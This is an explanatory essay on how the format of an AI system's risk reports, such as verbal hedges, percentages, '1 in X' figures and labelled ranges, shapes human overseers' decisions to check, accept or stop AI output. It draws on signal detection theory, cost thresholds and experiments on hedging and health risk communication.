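# How the format of an AI system's risk reports affects human oversight decisions

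## AI risk reports and the decision an overseer makes

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person watches what the system does and steps in when something looks wrong. The person needs some sign of when to look, and often the system itself provides it by indicating, along with its output, how sure it is or what could go wrong. A *risk report* is any such message, from a bare percentage to a request for permission. The *overseer* is the person who receives it and decides whether to accept, check or stop what the system proposes. The *format* is how the report expresses the risk, whether in words, numbers, pictures or alarm levels. Format is separate from the size of the risk, since a 3% chance of failure can appear in any of these forms.

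*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches CT scans of the head for bleeding. It gives each scan a score for the probability of a haemorrhage and highlights the suspect regions. Separate oversight software can raise an alert when a diagnosis looks mistaken. A chatbot more often expresses doubt in a sentence, adding to its answer that it may have picked the wrong item. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps on its own, may stop and request permission. For example, a coding agent shows the command it wants to use to delete a folder and waits for a yes or a no. The request contains no probability, but the overseer can tell from the pause that this step differs from the ones the agent took without asking.

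All of these concern a single output or action when an overseer is deciding on it, while the system cards and safety reports that developers publish describe a whole model, usually around its release.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, which is partly why Gaube and colleagues set out to define the overseer's job. They divide it into monitoring and intervening. For monitoring to work, the relevant information must reach the overseer in time, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. The format of a risk report mainly affects noticing and interpreting. It cannot supply a warning that the system never produced, and it does little for an overseer who understands the danger but has no authority to intervene.

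### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an agent has finished a piece of work and the overseer can either accept it or check it first. A check costs c. If the work is wrong and nobody notices, the failure costs L. Assume that a check always finds the failure, and in time to prevent the loss. Write p for the probability that the work is wrong. Accepting without a look then costs pL on average, while checking costs c whatever happens. So checking is the cheaper choice when

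pL > c, or equivalently p > c/L.

If a check takes 5 minutes and an unnoticed failure takes 500 minutes to repair, checking saves time on average when the risk of failure is above 5/500, or 1%. At a 3% risk, accepting without checking leads to an average of 15 minutes of repairs, three times as long as the check. At a 0.4% risk, the average is 2 minutes, so the check takes longer than the repairs it would prevent.

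The overseer doesn't see p and acts on the risk they perceive after reading the report, so the format matters to the decision when it moves perceived risk across c/L. If the true risk is 3%, one overseer might read "a small chance of error" as something like 1 in 500 and accept, which leaves them 10 minutes worse off on average than checking. The same person might well have checked if the report had given the figure. A format that raises the perceived risk of another action from 20% to 40% would show a large effect in a survey, but it wouldn't change the decision here, because both figures are far above the 1% threshold and the overseer checks either way.

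A wrong decision matters more the further the true risk is from the threshold, where pL equals c, because the average loss is the difference between the two. At a true risk of 0.9%, a needless check wastes half a minute on average. The large losses occur when an overseer mistakes a large risk for a negligible one.

If a check catches a failure with probability d, it is worth making only when the failure risk is above c/(dL), where c is the time the check takes and L is the loss from a failure. A check that catches half of failures is therefore worth making only above a 2% risk. The overseer can also stop the action without checking it. If a good action is worth 50 minutes to the overseer, this beats a 5-minute check only when the chance that the action is good is below 5/50, which means a failure risk above 90%. With a reliable check, checking is best when the risk is between 1% and 90%.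 In practice, c and L are rough guesses, and c rises when a queue forms because time spent on one item is taken from another.

### Hits, false alarms and caution

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the many such decisions an overseer makes as a problem of signal detection, the branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise. Each decision has one of four outcomes.

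| | Overseer checks or rejects | Overseer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Output is bad | Hit | Miss |
| Output is good | False alarm | Correct rejection |

In a correct rejection, the overseer rightly rejects the idea that something is wrong and accepts a good output. Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, which produces misses. Under-reliance means rejecting output that is right, which produces false alarms. A needless check is a milder false alarm, since it takes time but the overseer still accepts the output. The same four names (hit, miss, false alarm and correct rejection) apply to an automatic alarm, for which people also want to know the predictive value, the chance that a flagged case is bad.

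An overseer's record can be summarised by their hit rate, which is the share of bad cases they flag, and their false-alarm rate, which is the share of good cases they flag. Both are needed to tell whether a new format has helped. For example, an overseer might review 100 agent actions, 20 of them bad, first with an old format and then with one of two new ones.

| | Bad actions flagged (of 20) | Good actions flagged (of 80) | Right decisions (of 100) | d′ |
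|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old format | 10 | 16 | 74 | 0.84 |
| New format A | 14 | 30 | 64 | 0.84 |
| New format B | 14 | 16 | 78 | 1.37 |

A has made the overseer more suspicious of everything, while B has helped them tell bad actions from good ones, but a study that counted only the bad actions caught would score the two equally. The statistic d′ ("d-prime") separates these effects. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, d′ rises when discrimination improves but stays the same when a general shift towards caution raises both rates.

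Added caution can still be useful. Suppose each flag leads to a 5-minute check that always works. Format A catches four more failures but requires eighteen more checks, which take 90 minutes. If an unnoticed failure wastes 20 minutes, A saves 80 minutes, for a net loss of 10. If a failure wastes 500 minutes, A saves 2,000. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above 1%, and since a fifth of the actions are bad, the overseer should check all of them, and anything that moves them toward doing so helps. So whether added caution helps depends on how cautious the overseer already was. Format B's better discrimination saves time in both cases, because its four extra checks take 20 minutes and catch four failures that would have wasted at least 80.

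*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar division for cases where a person chooses between their own answer and an AI's. It compares three scores: that of an ideal decision-maker, that of an ideal decision-maker who must accept the AI's answer as often as the real person does, and that of the real person. Suppose these scores are 90, 84 and 75 correct answers out of 100. The 6-point gap between the first two is the loss from accepting the AI's answer too often or too rarely, and the 9-point gap between the last two is the loss from accepting it in the wrong cases. A format that corrected only how often this person accepts the AI's answer could recover at most 6 points.

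*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports an experiment with a similar contrast. The researchers showed 210 adults in the United Kingdom recorded turns from a puzzle game. In the game, a person who can see the target pattern tells an AI which piece to place, and the AI picks from 24 easily confused pieces and replies. The AI was GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and it had chosen the right piece in only about 36% of the turns used. Each participant took the role of the person giving instructions, saw one version of the AI's messages, and chose whether to accept each move or intervene.

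| What participants saw | Wrong moves accepted | Correct moves accepted | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 78% | 79% | 1 |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% | 22 |
| Description plus hedges on wrong moves only | 36% | 74% | 37 |
| Description plus hedges set by the model's own uncertainty | 50% | 60% | 10 |
| Original message with the board visible | 30% | 65% | 35 |

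With the original messages, people accepted nearly every move and could not tell correct moves from wrong ones. Adding the description cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and left acceptance of correct ones unchanged. Hedges helped further when the researchers used the answers to place them on about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones, which no deployed system could do. For a realistic version, they added the same hedge whenever the model's stated beliefs were spread widely over the pieces, which put it on 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones. Participants then accepted slightly fewer wrong moves than with the description alone, and far fewer correct ones. The gap between acceptance of correct and wrong moves shrank from 22 points to 10, although that drop was not statistically significant. On these figures, hedges based on the model's own beliefs made participants more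 cautious but no better at telling correct moves from wrong ones. Participants were judging recordings and their choices had no consequences, so "accepted" means they said they would accept the move.

### What the experiments measure

Few studies record hits and false alarms this directly. Research on formats uses at least five kinds of measure:

- understanding: whether readers can find, remember or calculate with the number they saw
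- perceived risk: how likely the event seems to them, or how much it worries them
- trust: what they think of the system or of the information
- reliance: whether they follow the system's output or override it
- decision accuracy: whether they end up with the right answer

An overseer's understanding of a risk, their concern about it and their decision whether to check often don't change together, so a format that improves one can't be presumed to improve the others. An overseer can repeat "3 in 100" correctly and still feel that it is nothing to worry about. Another may worry about the risk but would have checked anyway.

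In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is observable behavior. People may trust a system in general but still overrule it in a case where they feel sure of their own judgment. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of what overseers will decide.

Many studies measure reliance on an AI by counting how often the person's final answer matches the AI's. That count includes doctors who changed their minds after seeing the advice, but also doctors who would have given the same answer anyway and so did not rely on it. Campagner and colleagues want researchers to record the person's answer before the advice as well. The first judgment, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight patterns. Two ratios from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues cover the informative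 ones. The first is how often the person switched to the AI's answer when they began wrong and the AI was right. The second is how often the person kept their answer when they began right and the AI was wrong. If a radiologist switches in 24 of 40 cases of the first kind and keeps their answer in 15 of 20 of the second, the ratios are 0.60 and 0.75. A format that produced blind agreement would push the first ratio towards 1 and the second towards 0.

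The difference shows in real data. Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four diagnostic studies with 330 practitioners and more than 15,000 decisions. Agreement between people and AI ran as high as 81%, yet the AI's influence on the quality of decisions varied a good deal from one study to another. (They also use "over-reliance" more widely than most, for any switch to the AI's answer, even from wrong to right. For judging oversight the narrower sense, accepting what is wrong, is the useful one.)

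Overseers may not make more accurate decisions even when they adjust their reliance on an AI sensibly in response to its reports. Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions got no better. The people also found the cases on which the AI was unsure hard, so overruling it gained them nothing. An overseer can use a confidence score to decide which cases to check, but still needs some way to find out what is wrong with them. This may partly explain why *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the benefits of confidence scores, and of training overseers, as inconsistent.

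### The Making Numbers Meaningful review

Much of the evidence on formats comes from medicine, where patients have to make sense of side effects, test results and chances of survival. In 2025 a group led by Jessica Ancker and Brian Zikmund-Fisher published Making Numbers Meaningful, a systematic review of experiments on health numbers. *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) explains how the review's design guards against treating one outcome as a stand-in for another.

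To qualify, a study had to show the same health-related quantity in at least two formats and measure at least one outcome in numbers. The search ran through 2020 and found 316 articles on probabilities. The reviewers broke each study into separate findings and sorted these by the formats compared, the outcome, and what the reader had to do with the number. These tasks include judging a single probability (a "point" task), comparing two, following one over time, and weighing several together. Overseers do versions of all four, for instance when they ask how likely an action is to fail or whether a second plan is safer than the first.

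An experiment that compares percentages, bar charts and icon arrays (grids of symbols in which the coloured ones stand for the people affected) contains three comparisons between pairs of formats. If it measures recall, the ability to spot the best treatment, and the choice of treatment, it produces nine findings, which may not agree. For example, writing a risk as "1 in 100" tends to make it seem larger than "1%" does, and also makes it harder to see which of two risks is bigger. Whether to recommend that format depends on its purpose, and no format in the review came out best for everything.

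In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), two experts scored the credibility of each finding from 1 to 10, based on sample size, statistics and how comparable the materials were. A conclusion counts as strong only if at least two credible findings consistently point the same way and at least one of them is highly credible. "Insufficient" can mean that there are too few good findings or that the findings contradict each other. By this demanding standard, most of the evidence on whether people can find, recall, compare or calculate with a single probability was weak or insufficient, largely because the experiments differed too much to combine.

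The companion article, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), counted 282 findings on how large or worrying a risk seemed and only 67 on what people did or intended to do. Several formats shifted perceptions with moderate or strong evidence. Only the "1 in X" format, anecdotes, and wording in terms of gains or losses had evidence that strong for effects on behaviour or intentions. Part of this gap reflects what researchers chose to measure, since many of the studies recorded only an immediate response, so other formats may also affect behaviour. Still, strong evidence that a format changes perceived risk does not prove that anyone will act differently.

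The review excluded studies of professional audiences, so it doesn't cover a radiologist reading a haemorrhage score or an engineer approving an agent's commands. Its participants were patients and other lay readers looking at health risks, whereas an overseer may read hundreds of reports about a machine's output and gradually learn how far to believe them. The review's "discrimination" outcome, with 14 findings on single probabilities, refers to telling a higher displayed probability from a lower one. None of its outcome categories records whether people let good cases through and stopped bad ones, so evidence on hits and false alarms has to come from experiments with alarms and AI advice.

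## Words such as "unlikely" compared with numbers

When an AI system describes a failure as "unlikely", it gives the overseer a *verbal label*, a word or phrase that stands for a probability. The system converts a probability into a word, and the overseer converts the word back into a rough probability and acts on it. Errors enter at both steps. There are fewer words than probabilities, so the system has to use the same word for different risks, and the overseer may attach a different number to that word from the one the system started with.

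*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) shows that expressing probabilities in a few words causes a minimum average error, even when writer and reader agree perfectly on what every word means. Suppose a writer has k words, each covering an equal slice of the scale from 0 to 100, and the reader always takes a word to mean the middle of its slice. Each slice is 100/k wide, and a probability picked at random from a slice lies, on average, a quarter of that width from the middle. The mean error is therefore 25/k points, which is 5 points for five words and about 2.3 for eleven.

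Five points can matter because many oversight decisions depend on small probabilities. In the earlier example of a 5-minute check and a 500-minute failure, checking is worthwhile when the risk is above 1%. A scale of five equal slices gives 0.4% and 3% the same lowest word, so the overseer needs the percentage to tell that they should accept the first action and check the second.

### What readers take the words to mean

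Disagreement about what a word means is usually a bigger problem than the shortage of words. A systematic review of 33 studies from 1967 to 2020 covered 145 verbal terms used in health information for lay readers. When researchers asked people to put a number on the terms, the pooled average was about 10% for "rare" and 84% for "very likely". But the average varied between studies, from 7% to 21% for "rare" and from 34% to 71% for "common". Individual answers ranged from 0 to 80% for "rare" and from 10% to 100% for "common", so some readers thought a "rare" event was more likely than others thought a "common" one was.

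An official definition doesn't solve this if readers have never seen it. The European Commission's guideline for medicine leaflets assigns a fixed range to each frequency word. "Rare" means that a side effect occurs in 0.01% to 0.1% of patients, "very rare" means anything below that, and "common" means 1% to 10%. Lay readers took "rare" to mean almost 10% on average, about a hundred times the top of its official range, and "common" to mean about 59%. They misjudged the words for rare events most often.

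If a coding agent used the European labels, misreading "rare" would do more harm than misreading "common" at the same 1% threshold, even though the error is smaller in percentage points. An overseer who reads "common" as 59% when the true risk is 5% is still right to check. But reading "rare" as 10% when the true risk is 0.05% leads them to spend 5 minutes on a check that prevents an average loss of 15 seconds. If most of the agent's actions are that safe, nearly all the checking time is wasted.

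Readers also interpret the same word differently depending on the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), which reviews the linguistics of such phrases, reports that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. In one experiment it cites, readers thought a "possible" case of deafness was more probable than a "possible" case of insomnia, although the two conditions were equally prevalent. The review of health studies found a small difference in the other direction, with "rare" averaging 10% for severe events and 14% for mild ones. Prevalence may explain the conflict, because readers give the same word higher numbers for more common events, and mild side effects are generally more common than severe ones.

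Politeness also makes these words harder to interpret. People soften criticism with words like "might", and they use such words more when they talk to someone of higher status. A reader who knows this can take an expression of doubt as tact. "This might delete some files you need" could reflect real doubt or only a courteous style.

### How language models use the same words

Language models and people attach different numbers to some probability words. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on eleven such words, ten times each, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the words in the same order as people do, and their numbers matched people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was on "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at about 37.

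The models also gave higher numbers than people to the other words, though by smaller margins. This shows in pairs of opposites, whose values would add up to 100 if the words were exact complements. For "likely" and "unlikely", the models' averages add up to about 96 and people's to 85. For "probable" and "improbable", the sums are about 91 for the models and 84 for people. A reader who takes a model's "unlikely" in the ordinary human sense will therefore tend to infer a smaller risk than the model would assign to that word.

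Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model uses probability words consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stood for. The second number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and 15 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For Mistral 7B, a small open model, the average difference was 27 points, worse than the 25 that always answering "50" would give. An overseer who has learned what "unlikely" means in one model's reports may have to relearn it when the developer switches to a cheaper model.

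These answers show how a model defines a word, which may differ from how it uses the word. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, studied use by having models attach an uncertainty phrase to each answer and recording which answers were correct. They then fitted a probability to each phrase, choosing the values that best predicted correctness. The table shows some of these values for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a set of science questions, alongside the average values that people gave in older studies.

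| Phrase | What people take it to mean | Value fitted to GPT-4o's correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| "almost certain" | 92% | 68% |
| "very likely" | 85% | 36% |
| "sure" | 83% | 84% |
| "likely" | 66% | 0% |
| "I think" | 63% | 71% |

"I think" was a better sign of a correct answer than "very likely" on these questions. The individual values are unreliable because the researchers fitted them to a few hundred questions, some phrases came up rarely, and several ended up with identical scores. They don't show that GPT-4o is always wrong when it writes "likely". But an overseer who ranked the answers by the ordinary meaning of the phrases would have put some in the wrong order.

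Models also seem to lose information when they report doubt in words instead of figures. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared the two by a measure called AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer comes with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They converted hedges into scores with a small program trained on human ratings of such sentences. These are their results for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini on three sets of factual questions:

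| Question set | Hedges, no instruction | Hedges, told to hedge when unsure | Confidence as a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| NQ-Open | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| PopQA | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

When the model was not told to hedge, its hedges were little better than chance on two of the three sets. Telling it to hedge helped, but the hedges did as well as a plain number only on SimpleQA.

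The ratings behind that program again show how much readers differ. Five people rated each of 10,000 model-written hedges. Tao and colleagues kept a hedge only if at least three of its ratings fell near the average that careful raters gave to hedges of that strength, which left 1,622. Careless raters account for some of the exclusions, but probably not all.

### Experiments with hedged answers

Wording strongly affects whether people accept an answer. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested dozens of opening phrases and measured the share of people who said they would rely on the answer that followed. The share was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase. The jump from "pretty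 sure" to "pretty confident" may therefore be partly noise, but the jump from 4% to 96% is too large to be noise. The figures don't measure whether the accepted answers were right.

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the United States eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot. Four of the eight answers were wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, half the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

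First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 81% to 75% and raised the share of correct final answers from 64% to 73%. With impersonal hedges, the figures were 78% and 68%, but these changes were not statistically significant. The group with no AI got 74% right, so first-person hedges only brought accuracy back to roughly what it would have been without the AI.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was more likely to be wrong. Any gain had to come from what people did after reading it. An exploratory analysis splits the results by whether the AI was right. For each case, the table restates the results as the percentage of final answers that matched the AI's, and it includes the d′ (discrimination) calculated from the two percentages.

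| What people saw | Matched the AI when it was wrong | Matched the AI when it was right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 35% | 78% | 1.15 |
| Plain answers only | 67% | 89% | 0.76 |
| First-person group, plain answers | 56% | 92% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 48% | 89% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, plain answers | 67% | 95% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 52% | 83% | 0.91 |

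The percentages come from several statistical models with wide margins of error, so small differences in d′ mean little. Still, people in the first-person group told right answers from wrong ones about equally well whether or not the answer had a hedge, and did so better than people who never saw a hedge. The hedges seem to have improved people's judgment in general more than their judgment of the particular answers that were hedged, perhaps because a few admissions of doubt were enough to make them check the search engine's work. In the impersonal group, a hedge cut acceptance of wrong answers by 15 percentage points and of correct ones by 12, so it seems mostly to have made people more cautious.

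Participants' reports of their own behavior fit this account. Those in the first-person group said they had searched the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of plain ones. They were also less willing to use the system, scoring 2.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for people who saw only plain answers.

*人机互动中不确定性表达的双重效应* ("The dual effects of expressing uncertainty in human-machine interaction", 2025), a Chinese experiment, also found lower trust together with more checking. Its 547 participants discussed a contested scientific topic with a language model. Highly uncertain statements made them trust the information less and see more risk, but they also asked more questions and stayed in the conversation longer.

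Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, got a less encouraging result on decisions. Their 301 participants in the United States read a language model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions, along with its explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did worse, with AUCs of about 0.59 to 0.60, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

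The researchers then had the models rewrite the explanations to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, at three different lengths. As intended, people were more confident when the wording was surer. Their confidence also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help them pick out the wrong answers. So the length of an explanation can work against a hedge at the top of it.

Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if a model hedged in line with its internal probability. They kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match that probability, with "not sure" on low-probability answers and "sure" on high-probability ones. In that subset, people were much better at judging the model's answers. People also had to give their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and these did not become more accurate. This is weaker evidence than a direct test, because nobody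 in the experiment used a model whose hedges matched its confidence throughout. A person who did might learn over many questions that its "not sure" was worth acting on.

In *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (2025), Xu, Song and Lee had 156 people play Codenames, a word-guessing game, with advice from a simulated language model that expressed high, medium or low uncertainty. Medium uncertainty gave the best results for trust, satisfaction and performance, however accurate the advice was. If people used a hedge purely as information about risk, confident wording should have done best when the advice was good, and doubtful wording when it was bad. Perhaps confident wording discouraged players from thinking for themselves, while very doubtful wording led them to reject useful advice.

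### Why hedging helped in some experiments and not others

One difference is that Kim's participants could search the web for a better answer when they doubted the one they were given, while most of Steyvers's participants knew little about the subjects. Steyvers's participants kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Picking at random among the other three options would have been right about 20% of the time, so they had some knowledge, but not enough to improve on the model's answers.

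The number of options also matters, because rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question leaves the right one. If Steyvers's participants had applied the same doubts to yes-or-no questions on which the model was right 39% of the time, 61% of their switches would have been correct. Doubting the model therefore helps participants more in Kim's design than it would on four-option questions. Overseers of AI agents sometimes need only to block a harmful command, but when they reject flawed code, they still need working code.

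Kim's search engine was also wrong half the time, which makes almost any added caution look good. In the impersonal group, a hedge cost 11.7 points of accuracy when the AI was right and gained 15.2 when it was wrong. If a share q of the answers is wrong, the hedge raises overall accuracy only when

15.2q > 11.7(1 − q), or q > 11.7/26.9 ≈ 43%.

The first-person hedge has a loss of 3.0 points and a gain of 8.4, so it breaks even at a failure rate of about 26%. Both break-even rates rest on rough estimates and assume that people would react in the same way to a more accurate system. But an agent that fails on 3% of its actions is far below either rate, so randomly placed hedges would probably lower the share of right decisions about its actions. The hedges could still be worthwhile if missing a failure is a hundred times as bad as having to do a check.

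A system that hedged mainly on its wrong answers would do better than this. In a puzzle-game experiment by Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, hedges helped participants when they were placed only on wrong moves, but not when they were set by the model's own uncertainty. Those participants had no web search. Even a hedge that carries no information may help an overseer who can easily check the answer, provided it prompts the check, but an overseer who can't check depends on hedges appearing on the wrong answers.

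### The case for words

Ulmer and colleagues report that speakers tend to prefer words and listeners tend to prefer numbers. An overseer reading a risk report is in the listener's position. In the review of health studies, majorities of 54% to 95% in 10 of 12 samples wanted numbers, either alone or with words. Speakers lean towards numbers too in medicine and intelligence analysis, where a misunderstanding can have serious consequences. These preferences weaken a common defence of verbal labels, which is that everyone finds them natural. Kim and colleagues chose words for their experiment partly for that reason, citing research that people find them more intuitive than numbers.

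Words are easier to justify when the evidence is vague. An agent about to run a script on a kind of database it has never handled has no track record from which to estimate a failure rate, so reporting "a 37% chance of failure" would suggest a calculation that nobody made. Listeners treat 50 as a round figure but 52 as exact, so an unwarranted decimal or non-round number can mislead by itself. The agent can avoid implying such precision by reporting that the script "may well fail".

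A numerical range can express the same vagueness, though, and also show how great it is. "Somewhere between 10% and 60%" makes clear that the system has little to go on. With "possible", the overseer can't tell whether the evidence is poor or the word simply covers a wide range of probabilities. The overseer also can't always tell why the system hedged. About half of Kim's participants who saw hedges took them to mean that the system could not properly answer the question. A few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem more human. People who read a hedge as a legal disclaimer have little reason to check anything.

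Words can also give the reason for the doubt, which a percentage can't. An overseer who reads "I'm not sure this works, because the tests don't cover the payment module" knows where to look. This is a reason to add a sentence of explanation whether the report gives the risk in words or as a number.

### A word followed by its range

A compromise is to print both the word and the numbers, as in "unlikely (10% to 30%)". *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk* (2024), a systematic review, recommends this for conversations with patients. It also identifies five terms that lay people and health professionals interpret fairly consistently across studies.

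| Term | Typical meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90% | 80–95% |
| Likely, probable | 70% | 60–80% |
| Possible | 40% | 30–60% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 10–30% |
| Very unlikely | 10% | 5–15% |

(It also advises writing the figures as "20 in 100" instead of "20%".)

When readers can see the range, they no longer have to guess what the writer meant by the word. A developer can also make the system's word choice consistent by having the system produce a number first and having ordinary software choose the word from a fixed table. That would avoid the errors that Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small open models made when they converted between numbers and words themselves.

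Printing the range beside each term doesn't help if the scale is too coarse for the overseer's threshold. The lowest term in the table starts at 5%, so an overseer whose threshold is 1% would have to check every action rated on that scale, including those labelled "very unlikely". The European side-effect bands go much lower and would suit this overseer well if the numbers were printed beside them. "Rare (0.01% to 0.1%)" would mean accept, and "common (1% to 10%)" would mean check.

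The same bands work less well for an overseer whose checks take longer. If a check takes 25 minutes instead of 5, the threshold rises to 5%, in the middle of "common". Checking then wastes 20 minutes on average if the true risk is 1%, and accepting without a check loses 25 minutes on average if it is 10%. Both risks are labelled "common", so the label doesn't help the overseer decide whether to check. A developer who knows the threshold can put the edge of a band there. When overseers have different thresholds, or one overseer handles actions with very different stakes, a single estimate beside the word is more useful than the band alone.

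The evidence for the combined format is mostly about people's understanding and preferences. In the six health samples where people could choose between words, numbers and both, 18% to 54% chose both. The hedging experiments by Kim, Steyvers and Xu and colleagues used words without numbers, so they didn't test whether adding a numerical range leads people to accept more good answers and fewer bad ones. It's also unclear how far a familiar word keeps its ordinary meaning when a number contradicts it. A reader who would normally take "common" to mean 59% may still find "common (1% to 10%)" more alarming than "1% to 10%".

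## Percentages, frequencies and "1 in X" for a single risk

An AI system can write a single risk estimate in several ways. A 2% risk is also 0.02, 2 in 100, 20 in 1,000 or 1 in 50. These are equal, but the reader has to do different work to interpret each one. Suppose an overseer checks any agent action with a failure risk above 1%, and one action has a 2% risk and another a 0.4% risk. The overseer has to compare both risks with the 1% threshold in whichever format the system uses.

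| First action | Second action | What the overseer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | Compare each figure with 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.004 | Count the zeros after the decimal point |
| 2 in 100 | 4 in 1,000 | Notice that the denominators differ and convert one of them |
| 20 in 1,000 | 4 in 1,000 | Remember that the threshold is 10 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 250 | Remember that a larger second number means a smaller risk |

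In the "1 in X" format, a larger X means a smaller risk, but the format can still be useful. To check a risk against a 1% threshold, the overseer only has to see whether X is below 100. An overseer who approves 250 actions a week, each with a 1 in 50 risk of failure, can also divide 250 by 50 to estimate that about 5 will fail.

The evidence doesn't favour any format for finding or remembering a figure. In one of the more credible experiments that Ancker and colleagues reviewed, people found numbers more easily in a table of drug effects when it gave percentages instead of rates per 1,000. Two others compared rates with percentages and got opposite results.

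Advice on comparing risks is clearer. Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2013) favour percentages for comparing separate risks, because the reader looks at one number per option instead of two. Their paper, *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, is guidance for designers of patient decision aids, materials that help patients choose between treatments. Writers who use frequencies should keep the denominator the same, since Ancker and colleagues found at least moderate evidence that people calculate better with rates when the denominators match.

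### Why "1 in 50" seems larger than 2%

Ancker and colleagues collected 22 findings on whether the "1 in X" format changes how likely or worrying a risk seems. In 16 of them, the risk seemed larger in that format, though in two of these only under some conditions. The other six showed no such effect. The reviewers grade this evidence as strong. They had only three findings on what people intend to do, and grade that evidence as moderate. Two showed a stronger response to "1 in X" and one showed no difference.

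If overseers react as these lay readers did, the format will matter mostly for risks just below their threshold for checking. An overseer who reads "1 in 167" and feels that the risk is above 1% will spend 5 minutes on a check that prevents an average loss of 3 minutes. The format presumably makes safe and dangerous actions alike seem riskier, so it should produce more hits and more false alarms without helping overseers tell the two kinds of action apart. Mixing formats could be worse, because an overseer who sees "1 in 80" for one action and "2%" for another may check the "1 in 80" action first, although its risk is only 1.25%. Trevena and colleagues advise against using "1 in X" for any kind of task.

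Writing a risk as "2%" or "2 in 100" seems to make little difference. Trevena and colleagues reported some evidence that frequencies make a risk seem larger than percentages do, especially to people who are less comfortable with numbers. The later review by Ancker and colleagues contradicts this. Five of its six findings showed no difference in how large the risk seemed, and the sixth compared percentages in a table with rates in running text, so the layout could explain its result. Ancker and colleagues grade the evidence for "no difference" as strong. It is unclear whether the two formats lead to different behaviour, because the review had only two findings on that and they conflicted.

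### Denominators and decimals

Changing 2 in 100 to 20 in 1,000 might make a risk feel larger, because 20 is more than 2. Psychologists call this denominator neglect. A well-known pair of experiments found that people's worry depended more on the first number than on the second, but other experiments found no effect. Ancker and colleagues rate the nine findings on changing denominators as insufficient to settle the question.

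Keeping one denominator is still sensible, though it is harder for an agent than for a medicine leaflet because agent actions can range from nearly harmless to very dangerous. If one action has a 0.05% risk and another a 30% risk, a common denominator gives 5 in 10,000 and 3,000 in 10,000, and Trevena and colleagues note that people understand and remember small denominators such as 100 better than large ones such as 10,000. Percentages avoid this problem, but small risks then need a decimal point. Some studies suggest that people find 0.1% harder than 1 in 1,000, but Trevena and colleagues suspect that the difficulty lies in converting one into the other, which an overseer rarely has to do.

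Extra decimals in percentages seem to do harm. In a large experiment that Ancker and colleagues describe, people remembered whole percentages best and did worse with each added decimal, up to three. They trusted figures with no decimals or one decimal most, and longer figures made the risk seem larger. Each result rests on a single credible finding.

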